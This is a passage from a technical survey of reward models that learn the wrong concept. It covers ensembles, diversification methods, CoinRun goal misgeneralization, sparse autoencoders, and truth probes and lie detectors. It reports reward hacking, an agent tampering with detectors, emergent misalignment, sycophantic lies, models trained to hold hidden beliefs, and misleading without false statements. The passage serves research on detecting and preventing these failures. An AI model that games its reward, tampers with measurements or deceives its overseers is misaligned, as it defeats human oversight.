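$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average error})=\mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J},\qquad \mathbb E[\text{disagreement}]=\frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u),$$

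where disagreement is the mean squared distance of the scores from their average. Adding members reduces only the second part of the error. The shared part does not appear in the disagreement at all, so a unanimous ensemble may be unanimously wrong.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the scores can reveal the shared error. If five reward models all score confident answers one point too high, their scores are the same as they would be if confidence deserved the extra point. Distinguishing the two cases requires outside evidence, such as a checked answer.

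Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that if the errors of the reward models in an ensemble are unbiased, then as the ensemble grows, a policy trained on it does as well as one trained on the true reward. If the models share errors, reward hacking persists. Unbiased errors are a strong assumption when two concepts coincide in training, because the same inductive bias pushes every model towards the same concept.

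Generative judges share many errors too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found an average correlation of $\rho=0.39$ between the errors of nine language-model judges. A standard formula for the number of independent votes that $n$ such judges are worth gives

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}=\frac{9}{1+8\times0.39}\approx2.2.$$

All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judge configurations with an average correlation of 0.36 were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. By the same formula, even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be equivalent to only $1/0.36\approx2.8$. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between those from different families, so adding a new family helps more than adding a new prompt.

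### Forcing the candidates apart

Other methods train the candidates to differ. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, use the example of a classifier that has seen cows on grass and camels on sand. It could have learned the animal or the background, and a single labelled photograph of a cow in the desert would show which. Their method, DivDis, trains one network with several output layers, or heads, each of which is a separate classifier. It needs labelled training data and a set of unlabelled inputs from the new conditions. With $f_i$ for head $i$, training minimises

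$$\sum_i\mathcal L_{\text{fit}}(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j}I(\hat y_i;\hat y_j)+\lambda_2\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big).$$

The first term makes every head fit the training labels. The second is the mutual information between two heads' predictions $\hat y_i$ and $\hat y_j$ on the unlabelled inputs, which is zero when one prediction gives no information about the other. The third keeps each head's overall mix of predictions close to an expected mix $p(y)$, which stops a head from minimising the second term by giving every new input the same label. Lee and colleagues train the heads' predictions to be independent rather than opposite because a head that reversed another's prediction on every new photograph would still be using the same feature.

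One test of DivDis used bird photographs in which every waterbird in the training set had water behind it and every landbird had land. With 16 labels used to choose the better of its two heads, DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background. An ordinary ensemble of two reached 34.8%, and choosing its better member raised this only to 36.0%, so the labels helped little when the candidates didn't really differ.

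Independence is the right target only if the two concepts are unrelated in the new data. If the four kinds of answer in the worked example are equally common among the unlabelled inputs, a head that tracks correctness and a head that tracks confidence have no mutual information. But if only 10% of the inputs separate the concepts, split evenly between the two kinds, the same heads have a mutual information of 0.37, more than half the maximum of 0.69. The objective would then penalise the pair of heads the developer wants.

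A related method, D-BAT, from *Agree to Disagree* (2022), trains the candidates to disagree as much as possible on new, unlabelled data, which suits data where the two concepts always conflict. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found that each method worked best on a different mixture of agreeing and conflicting examples, and lost up to 30 points of accuracy on other mixtures. When the concepts also coincided in the unlabelled data, both methods fell to chance accuracy.

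Benoit and colleagues also found that using the second-best network design or pretraining method instead of the best could lower performance by 20 points, and that training more than two candidates did not make up for this. They proved that even if a set of candidates is almost twice as large as the set of unlabelled inputs, and every pair disagrees on at least half of those inputs, it can still contain no candidate better than guessing, because there are too many ways to disagree. The methods work when the network's inductive bias makes the intended concept one of the easier ones to find.

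In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) try to make the method less dependent on the mixture. The developer sets a minimum share of new inputs on which the concepts should differ, such as 10%. ACE finds the inputs where the heads disagree most and trains the heads to disagree more confidently on those, without forcing disagreement on the rest. With the minimum set at 10%, ACE beat the other methods when the concepts differed on 10% of the inputs. With the minimum at 50%, it was best when the concepts differed on at least half the inputs, but did poorly when they differed on fewer. The developer therefore still needs a rough idea of the mixture. Daniels and colleagues could estimate it from the validation loss, more reliably on artificial data than on realistic data. They also warn that the heads may learn to disagree about something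 irrelevant.

### Concept extrapolation and the CoinRun remedy

ACE ("algorithm for concept extrapolation") is part of a research programme led by Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman at the company Aligned AI. They call it "model splintering" when concepts that worked in one set of conditions stop working in another. Concept extrapolation means extending such a concept correctly to the new conditions. When the concept is a goal or a preference, they call this value extrapolation.

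Armstrong and Gorman argue that solving this problem would help with almost every approach to AI safety. For example, some researchers try to limit an agent's side effects with a formal measure of how much the agent changes what it could achieve. This measure tracks side effects in ordinary situations but can fail to track them in unusual ones. Similarly, a reward based on gas detectors tracks the state of the atmosphere until the agent tampers with the detectors.

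This account convincingly describes what the problems have in common, but one remedy may not work for all of them, because they differ in how easily anyone can obtain and judge cases where the candidate concepts differ. Some early evidence on tampering comes from Daniels and colleagues, who tested ACE on data where the intended concept was a good outcome and the rival was that every measurement reported one. On one of two data sets, ACE distinguished real successes from faked ones almost as well as the best existing method, without using labels from the data that contained the fakes.

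*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) applied an earlier version of ACE to the agent that learned to run right instead of getting the coin. The agent first trained on the usual levels, with the coin at the right-hand end. It then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, recording the first 50 steps of each but receiving no reward. From these recordings, ACE produced two reward functions that both fit the original rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person could then choose the intended function by comparing a high-scoring image for each, and the agent trained further on that function. The table shows how often each agent got the coin in 50,000 new levels.

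| Agent | Got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| Trained on the average of both reward functions | 65.4% |
| Trained on the reward function a person chose | 71.7% |

The best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels, although the paper's full title claims a solution to the problem. In some of these levels, the agent may have died on the way to the coin, which would show a lack of skill rather than the wrong goal. In at least one level, the agent turned back for a coin that the ordinary agent had passed. This method requires only unrewarded exploration of the new levels and one human choice, whereas adding training levels with the coin moved requires rewards in those levels.

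### How many questions it takes

One reliable label can decide between two candidates if they disagree about the case being labeled. If a person prefers a correct, hesitant answer to a wrong, confident one, that rules out the candidate that rewards only confidence. More generally, $k$ yes-or-no labels have at most $2^k$ possible sequences of answers. The labels can't distinguish two candidates that predict the same sequence, so $k$ labels can decide among at most $2^k$ candidates. Ten labels could in principle pick one candidate out of 1,000, but only if each question splits the remaining candidates roughly in half. If each question could rule out only one candidate, picking one might take 999 labels.

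Real annotators make mistakes. Suppose they are right 90% of the time, as in the worked example, and their errors are independent. If a developer collects labels until one candidate is three ahead, the odds are 729 to 1 that this candidate is the intended concept. This takes just under four labels on average.

Keeping several candidates reduces the number of labels needed, mainly by showing the developer which pairs to label. If one pair in a thousand separates the concepts, a developer who labels pairs at random needs 1,000 labels on average to reach the first useful one. With two candidates that track the two concepts, the developer can find such pairs immediately by looking for where the candidates disagree. In one of Lee, Yao and Finn's tests, a single label was enough to find the better head when inputs were chosen for the most disagreement.

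Disagreement in a plain ensemble is a much worse guide. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study of language reward models by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving, which found that choosing what to label by ensemble disagreement worked no better than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving suspected their models were too similar because they all came from the same pretrained model.

A single model's uncertainty can also point to the wrong cases. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask an expert what to do whenever it was unsure of its next action. Even rare requests improved its performance. But the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, where the coin had been in training, and hardly ever when it came across the coin in the middle of the level, because a policy can pursue the wrong goal confidently. A second candidate that rewarded getting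 the coin would have disagreed with the policy there.

Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, tested the idea on full-size reward models. They attached 100 small heads to a reward model with 2 billion parameters and added a fixed random network to each head to keep the heads different. They then tested the heads on a few labelled pairs of the kind they cared about and weighted each head in proportion to $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the number of pairs it got wrong. The table shows the accuracy on RewardBench, using separate labelled pairs for each of its component data sets.

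| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original reward model | 88.4% |
| Plain average of the heads | 87.1% |
| Reweighted with 1 label | 86.5% |
| Reweighted with 5 labels | 88.5% |
| Reweighted with 10 labels | 89.7% |
| Best possible weights, found using the test answers | 93.1% |

Using a single label made the results slightly worse, so these heads were much harder to tell apart than the two candidates in the worked example. The last row shows that the heads contained a better reward model than the one found with ten labels.

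If none of the candidates represents a concept, no number of labels can select it. On HH-RLHF, using harmlessness labels to reweight the heads raised their accuracy on harmlessness from 50.9% to 57.7%, whereas fine-tuning the reward model for harmlessness reached 73.3%. On four other data sets with larger changes in the inputs, reweighting did not help, probably because no combination of heads came close to the intended behaviour.

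Someone must also be able to answer the questions correctly, and some cases are too hard for any person to judge. An annotator who likes a confident tone may prefer the wrong answer every time, and more labels would then only make the developer more certain of the wrong candidate.

### Acting before anyone has answered

A system that has to act before it gets an answer can combine the candidates' scores. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists three rules that researchers have studied: the mean, the worst case (the lowest score any member gives), and a score that accounts for the members' uncertainty. The table applies the first two rules to the two candidates in the worked example.

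| Answer | Correctness model | Confidence model | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, confident | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Correct, hesitant | 2.2 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Wrong, confident | 0 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Wrong, hesitant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both rules favour answers that satisfy both candidates, which is harmless as long as such answers exist. The CoinRun agent trained on the average of two reward functions benefited because it could often get the coin and then reach the end of the level. But some questions have no answer that is both correct and confident, because the evidence is uncertain. The worst-case rule then gives the best available answer the same score as a wrong one. Adding candidates makes this worse because it can only lower the minimum. If a third candidate rewarded brevity alone, even a correct, confident answer would score 0 if it was long.

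The worst-case rule can also fail because comparisons do not determine the absolute level of rewards. One member might score every answer to a prompt five points lower than the others, so it would always supply the minimum and the rest of the ensemble would have no influence. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small penalty during training that kept the two scores in each pair centred near zero.

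In their experiments, the worst-case rule generally did worse than the others. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, although more cautious rules did slightly better with small reward models on the Reddit task. Afrin and Shihab compared six ways of using five judges to choose among 32 answers to school mathematics problems. The rules chose a correct answer for between 7.5% and 10.8% of the problems, although 37% had a correct answer among the candidates. No rule was reliably better than the plain mean. The language model that wrote the answers was very weak, so the results might differ with a better one.

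Cautious rules can respond only when the candidates disagree. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), for instance, trains several estimates of each action's value and uses their standard deviation to measure uncertainty. This helps if the estimates diverge in unfamiliar situations, but if they all overrate the same action, the discount for uncertainty is small and the agent takes that action.

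Another form of caution is to keep a policy close to a trusted reference model during its initial training. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) found that more conservative initial training could lead to more reward hacking when the policy later continued learning from a reward model, as the policy moved into outputs unfamiliar to the reward model.

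## What the inside of the model can settle

Two reward models' scores can match on every answer even if the models calculate them differently. To ask a person to choose between candidate concepts, an experimenter needs answers that would score differently under each concept. An experimenter who can alter the network's internals may not need such answers.

Suppose the reward model in the worked example computes one internal value for correctness and another for confidence, then combines them into a score. The experimenter gives it an ordinary training pair, with one answer that is correct and confident and one that is wrong and hesitant, and sets one of the internal values to zero for both answers. The table shows how much higher the first answer then scores than the second in five models that fit the training data equally well.

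| What the model rewards | No change | Confidence set to zero | Correctness set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Confidence | 2.2 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Each property, with 1.1 points | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Only the two together | 2.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Either one | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The two interventions distinguish all five models, even though neither answer is a separating case. But the experimenter has to know which internal value is which, and can't learn this by observing them on the training pairs, where the two values always rise and fall together.

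### The disjunction problem

Philosophers of mind face a similar difficulty. Causal theories of content hold, roughly, that a mental state represents dogs because dogs cause it. But a fox in poor light can cause the same state. The theory allows the state to mean "dog or fox" just as well as "dog", so it doesn't support our ordinary judgment that the person who took the fox for a dog made a mistake. Jerry Fodor made this famous in 1984 as the disjunction problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, no solution is generally accepted.

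Suppose an internal value in a reward model was high for every correct, confident answer in training, and is also high for a new answer that is confident but false. The high value for the new answer is an error if the internal value represents correctness, but not if it represents confidence or "correct or confident".

An early proposal was that an internal state represents only what causes it under normal conditions, such as good light. This helps little with a reward model, because the obvious choice of normal conditions is the training data, where the two properties always occurred together.

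Fodor's own answer was to compare the two causal links. Foxes cause the state only because dogs do. If dogs stopped causing it, foxes would too, but if foxes stopped, dogs would still cause it. Fodor called this asymmetric dependence, and on his account it is why the state means "dog".

This suggests a test for networks. An experimenter edits the network so that correct answers no longer raise the internal value, and checks whether confident falsehoods still raise it. Then they restore the network, edit it so that confident falsehoods no longer raise the value, and check whether correct answers still do. If correct answers still raise the value after the second edit, but confident falsehoods don't after the first, the value represents correctness. In the model that gives 1.1 points to each property, each property still raises the score when the other's link is cut, so the test does not identify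 either one as what the score represents. An experimenter can also cut a link in a large network in many ways, which may give different results.

### Function and selection history

According to teleosemantics, another family of theories, a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, and its function comes from the history that produced it. A heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood is why animals have hearts. For a network, the corresponding test is what training rewarded.

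Martínez, in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, shows why this does not settle the question. He imagines a creature, Democritus, with a mechanism that switches on near anything orange and round and makes him eat it. Most orange, round things nearby are peaches, which are good for him, and the mechanism has spread through the population for that reason. Its function could be to indicate peaches or to indicate orange, round things.

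We can't tell from the benefits whether the mechanism detects peaches or orange, round things, because the total is the same either way. Suppose that Democritus meets 100 orange, round things. He gains 1 point from each of the 90 that are peaches and loses 0.2 points on each of the other 10. If the mechanism is a peach detector, its 90 successes gain 90 points and its 10 false alarms lose 2, for a total of 88. If it is a detector of orange, round things, all 100 count as successes, worth an average of 0.88 points each, which is also 88 in total.

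When correctness and confidence coincide in the training pairs, every update that rewards one also rewards the other. A defender of the theory could still say that the score has the function of indicating correctness, because the annotators chose answers for being correct and correctness therefore explains the updates. This would be equally true of a network that gives all the weight to confidence. We might be justified in calling that network faulty because it had never performed its function, but knowing the function would not help us predict its scores.

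Martínez builds the content out of the competing candidates instead of choosing one. On this view, the state represents the cluster of properties that some mechanism in the world keeps together, as the biology of peaches keeps their colour, shape and nutrients together. In the causal graph described earlier, where a writer's knowledge produces both correctness and a confident tone, the best candidate might be something like "written by somebody who knows the subject". Designers who want correctness would have to distinguish it from this third concept as well as from a confident tone.

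### Content from outside the network

Cappelen and Dever (2021) apply externalism to AI in *Making AI Intelligible*. Externalists hold that what a word or state is about depends partly on things outside the speaker or system, such as the history that connects it to the world. The book's main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary network that gives a mortgage applicant called Lucie a credit score of 550. Lucie asks what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness, and the bank can't answer her by showing her the network's calculations, even if it shows her all of them.

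Cappelen and Dever look for the answer in the system's causal history. SmartCredit learned from millions of old cases that human assessors scored for creditworthiness. With other training data, the same initial program might have learned to predict political affiliation. They argue that existing externalist theories rely too much on features peculiar to humans, and that philosophers need to generalise these theories before applying them to AI.

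For a reward model, the corresponding test is to examine the annotators' instructions and what they meant by "better". If they were judging correctness, the score is about correctness even if the network computes it from tone, and a high score for a confident falsehood is an error. This gives designers a clear standard for mistakes. But two identical networks with different histories could have scores about different things, so on this view inspecting the network alone cannot settle what its score is about.

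The three accounts differ in how they cope with the four grades of coincidence:

| Where the concepts coincide | Asymmetric dependence | Selection history | Externalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the sample only | Edits to the network can separate them | Undecided until training includes a separating case | Decided if the annotators meant one of them |
| In the whole training distribution | Edits can separate them | Undecided however long training lasts | Decided in the same way |
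| In every actual case | Edits can separate them | Undecided | Decided if people would judge an imaginary case differently |
| By necessity | Edits can separate two detectors, but not two links to the world | Undecided | People have two words, but perhaps for one property |

The last row covers the machine discussed earlier, which checks wire figures for straight sides and then for three angles. An engineer can disconnect either detector, so the mechanism has two parts whether or not being a triangle and being a trilateral are the same property.

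Developers mostly need to predict scores, so tests that change the network are the most useful to them. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, use three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. A pattern of activity represents a property only if the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses the pattern for its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. They illustrate the second condition with an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. Someone who reverses the tips can forecast prices very well, but those forecasts are not the uncle's beliefs, because he doesn't act on them.

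### Sparse autoencoders on preference models

To intervene on a concept, researchers first have to find it. A network's internal state is a long list of numbers, and a single number rarely corresponds to anything a person would recognise. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites this state as a sum of a few recognisable parts. If $\mathbf x$ is the state, it finds

$$\mathbf x\approx\mathbf b+\sum_i f_i(\mathbf x)\,\mathbf v_i,$$

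where each $\mathbf v_i$ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and $f_i(\mathbf x)$ is how strongly that feature is active. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalises activity, so only a few of the many thousands of features are active at once. People then name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. In Marks, Rager and colleagues' *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), this method left between 1% and 15% of the variation in the state unexplained.

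*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* applies the method to a reward model with about 7 billion parameters, trained on HH-RLHF. The researchers trained autoencoders with 32,000 features at each of six layers. They took the 2,000 pairs with the largest score differences, estimated which features mattered most, and removed those features one at a time to measure their actual effect on the score.

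Several features were superficial. One was active when an answer contained "I don't know", and removing it raised the score of one preferred answer from 4.79 to 6.02. Other features lowered the scores of answers with web addresses so much that one with a made-up address scored below an irrelevant fact about Paris. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer raised its score, and so did telling the user "You're right" and admitting a mistake the model had not made. Many other features looked like what the designers wanted, such as staying on topic.

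The training data partly explain this. A commenter counted 940 pairs where only the rejected answer contained a web address and 199 where only the preferred one did. Penalising addresses therefore ranks 83% of these pairs correctly, and the other 17% were apparently not enough to teach the model when an address is useful.

Removing the features, even several related ones, usually closed only part of the gap in scores, so the model must have stored the same preferences elsewhere too. Features for film titles and famous names seemed important, but the researchers could not use them to write answers that raised the score. Another commenter asked whether anybody needed autoencoders for this, since developers already find such patterns by reading high-scoring answers and editing them. The reply was that features also reveal unintended changes. For example, shortening an answer may remove its final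 full stop, and the feature for punctuation would show that.

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds an autoencoder into the reward model so that developers can trace each score to a few features. *SAFER* (2025) looks for safety-related features in an existing reward model and uses them to choose training pairs to corrupt or clean. *SparseRM* (2025) lists the ten features that best predict preferences on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and classifies four of them as being about correctness. The list includes features for "WRONG, untrue remarks", joking, and summarising statements. A joke feature could predict the right verdict on many of these questions without having anything to do with truth.

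Finding that a feature is active is also weaker evidence that the model relies on it than removing the feature and measuring how the score changes. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, can break a score down into contributions from each part of the network. In two production reward models, the size of a part's contribution did not predict how much the score changed when the researchers intervened on that part.

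### Removing a concept by hand

SHIFT, a method that Marks and colleagues tested on short professional biographies, is the clearest case of using a model's internals to settle what the training data left open. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label as well as profession did. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

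The classifier had mostly learned gender. To change this, Marks and colleagues identified the 67 features that most affected its predictions on the training set. A person looked at the texts that activated each feature and judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession, for instance because they promoted words associated with women. The researchers set those 55 to zero. In the table, the gender column shows how often the prediction matched the gender of the person described, so 50% is ideal. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

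| Version | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed by a person | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

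After retraining, the classifier did about as well as one trained on balanced data, although nobody had added labelled examples of male nurses or female professors. Retraining on the original biographies did not restore its reliance on gender, because the features responsible for it stayed at zero.

The missing information came from the person who judged the features. To get a gender classifier from the same biographies, labels and network, that person would have kept the gender features and removed those for profession. The person also read passages from outside the training set, taken from a large general collection called the Pile. Plenty of women in those texts are not nurses, so a feature for women looks different from a feature for nursing. When Marks and colleagues tried the method with single neurons, they could interpret almost none of them and gave up on that version.

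*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) explicitly describes this role for classifiers that predict from named concepts. An expert may keep a "spurious" concept that will be reliable in practice, or remove an essential one to see what the model would use instead.

The experiment was easy in some respects, because it involved two professions and a rival concept that anybody can recognise. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes a later method that got similar or slightly better results on the same task with three language models, using fewer features and much less computing time. Nobody has an equally simple way to recognise a feature for "sounds like an expert", which may respond to many of the same passages as a feature for being right.

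### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

SHIFT repairs a classifier after training. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes the unwanted concept during training. Researchers first identify directions in the network's activity that correspond to the concept. Each training step then erases those directions, so the model has to fit the data without them.

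*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with the paper's own, GRASP. The test uses emergent misalignment from insecure code, and the aim is to keep the model writing insecure code while removing the malicious character that came with it. The 32-billion-parameter model wrote insecure code 39.9% of the time before fine-tuning.

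| Method | Misaligned answers | Insecure code (the task) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| Concept ablation, principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| Concept ablation, sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| Labelled direction, one pass through the data | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Labelled direction, two passes | 3.3% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, three passes | 0.0% | 92.3% |

The better version of concept ablation reduced misalignment by seven eighths and kept 83% of the task improvement from fine-tuning. The fourth and fifth rows use a direction that the researchers found by comparing aligned and misaligned answers. Most of the misalignment returned on the second pass, which Gilligan-Lee and colleagues attribute to the model finding new directions for the same character. Removing one internal version of a concept therefore may not prevent the model from rebuilding it.

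GRASP needs no labels for the unwanted concept. It fine-tunes the model once in the ordinary way and finds the strongest pattern in how the weights changed. It then discards the result and fine-tunes the original model again, blocking any change along that pattern. The model keeps whatever it had already learned about the concept but does not come to rely on it more. This would be useful for a reward model, which may need to detect a confident tone to penalise unjustified confidence.

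Two assumptions replace the person's judgement. The unwanted concept must push the weights in one consistent direction, and it must push much harder than the task does. If $\alpha$ is the average strength of that push, $m$ the strength of the task's, and $r$ the number of different directions across which the task spreads, then Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that the match between the pattern they find and the true one is at least about

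$$1-\frac{2m}{\alpha\sqrt r},$$

apart from an error that shrinks with more data. If the unwanted push is five times as strong and the task spreads over 16 directions, the match is at least 0.9. But if correctness were the consistent push and confidence the scattered one, the method would find correctness and block it. They recommend inspecting the pattern before deciding whether to remove it, which brings the person back in.

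No method can find the right concepts in a network's activity without some such assumption. *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, by Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, points out that infinitely many sets of concepts fit equally well. The paper assumes that for every concept, two kinds of behaviour differ by a change in that concept alone. In its example, a model predicts whether people earn six figures, and gender changes the prediction only for middle-income occupations. Comparing the model's behaviour within that group isolates gender. The assumption would fail if correctness and confidence never changed the reward model's behaviour separately.

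### Labelled reward heads

Some reward models have parts named after the attributes they are meant to score. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) describes ArmoRM as having 19 of these parts, called heads, for attributes such as helpfulness and verbosity. Another component weights the heads according to the prompt. Multi-Head ProbeRM itself takes the plain average of five heads, so a developer can see exactly how much each contributed, but this does not show that a head measures what its name suggests.

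*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) notes that better answers are usually more helpful, more correct and more coherent, so a head that learned general quality could predict any of these labels well. In an informal audit of ArmoRM on 1,600 answers from HH-RLHF, its helpfulness and correctness scores had a correlation of 0.94.

The audit also checked how often individual heads scored the preferred answer higher, first on 800 ordinary pairs from HH-RLHF and then on pairs from HelpSteer2, a data set where people rated each quality separately. The answers in each HelpSteer2 pair differed clearly in one quality and by at most one point out of four in the others.

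| Head | HH-RLHF pairs | Pairs that isolate the quality |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 39.0% | 95.0% |
| Complexity | 38.0% | 85.7% |
| Coherence | 46.9% | 67.1% |
| Helpfulness | 42.9% | 67.0% |
| Correctness | 44.5% | 64.5% |

The first column is weak evidence of whether the heads measure what they are named for. Annotators chose some HH-RLHF answers for being harmless, and a refusal can be harmless and unhelpful, so even a perfect helpfulness head might score below 50%. The second column is better evidence. The verbosity head tracks verbosity, and the complexity head probably tracks complexity, although that test had only 35 pairs. The correctness head does better than chance, but it is the weakest of the five and gives almost the same ranking as the helpfulness head.

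The weights of ArmoRM's heads point in nearly perpendicular directions, which might seem to show that the heads measure different things. This is misleading when the network's internal states vary mostly along a few directions. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, use a measure of similarity that takes this into account:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\,w_B}},$$

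where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the states. Take two heads with weights $(1,3,0)$ and $(1,0,3)$. Their ordinary cosine similarity is 0.1, so they are almost perpendicular. If the states have a variance of 100 along the first axis and 1 along each of the others, with no correlation between axes, the measure is $100/109\approx0.92$, and the two heads will give nearly the same scores.

### Probes for truth

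If researchers could find where a reward model represents truth, they could check directly whether its score depends on that representation. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict from a network's internal activity whether a statement is true. Probes often do this well, but they are also trained on examples. If truth coincides with another concept in those examples, the probe may have learned the other concept instead.

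Levinstein and Herrmann argue that concepts that coincide in training are especially hard to separate when one of them is truth. Somebody has to label the training statements, so people must be able to agree on whether each one is true. Among such statements, truth nearly coincides with being commonly believed, being easy to check online, or being written in the style of Wikipedia. Adding disputed statements would separate these properties, but then nobody could be sure of the labels.

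In one study, researchers tested probes on LLaMA 30B, a language model from Meta. Probes trained on other subjects identified true scientific statements about 82% of the time. On negated versions of these statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%. Adding the original scientific statements and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised it only to between 53% and 60%. The probes had detected something that correlated with truth in plain affirmative sentences.

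A method called contrast-consistent search tries to avoid labels. It looks for a probe whose probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1 and are far apart. In Levinstein and Herrmann's tests, such probes met both requirements but were right only 50% to 57% of the time, mostly because they had learned to detect the word "not". The requirements are also too weak in principle. For any property $P$,

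$$\Pr(x\wedge P)+\Pr(\neg x\vee\neg P)=1,$$

so a probe for "true and commonly believed" can be just as consistent as a probe for "true".

Later work has partly resolved the trouble with negation. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) finds that probes on early layers can classify negated statements almost exactly backwards, while the same kind of probe on middle layers classifies them well. Ying and colleagues trained probes on five kinds of truth, including definitions, logic and facts about fictional worlds, and most of the probes transferred well from one kind to another.

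Nearly all of the same probes failed on sycophantic lies, where a model changes its answer to agree with the user. Their AUROC on these lies, the chance that a probe ranks a random true answer above a random false one, was about 0.55. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A probe trained on every kind of case at once did well on all of them, so the network does contain a general direction for truth, but training on a few kinds was not enough to find it.

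The model might not use that general direction. When Ying and colleagues pushed the network's activity along it, the model's answers got slightly worse, whereas pushing along directions specific to one subject made the model more confident in correct answers. A reward model could likewise contain a good general representation of truth that has no effect on its score.

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built separating cases for probes in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. In one test, earlier examples in the prompt rewarded false answers, which made the true answer less likely than the false one. In another, the model played a character who privately believed something false. In the third, the prompt asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the probe had to rank "(13)", which is true but breaks the instruction, above "[11]", which is false but follows it. They also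 compared true and false answers under a prompt that told the model to be, for example, a flat-earther. The table gives the AUROC of several probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe learned from | Flat-earther and similar | True answer unlikely | Character's belief | True answer disobeys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
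| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| The new probe | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

All the older probes in the table ranked false, obedient answers above true, disobedient ones. In their training data, telling the truth had usually also meant doing what was expected. Unlike that data, the new probe's training data included questions where the prompt demanded the wrong answer, so answering truthfully meant disobeying.

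There may be other rival properties that nobody has thought of. On another model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three tests almost perfectly but still scored 0.171 on the flat-earther comparison. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that some further property must be distorting its score.

Probes also do worse on lies that come from training than on lies that a prompt requests. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four detectors on 31 models. All four worked better on more capable models when a prompt had asked for the lie. On 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, the detectors that used internal activity or output probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that read the models' written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs.

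Even a perfect lie detector would miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, finds that some models can reliably mislead people without saying anything false.

### Finite tests of the inside

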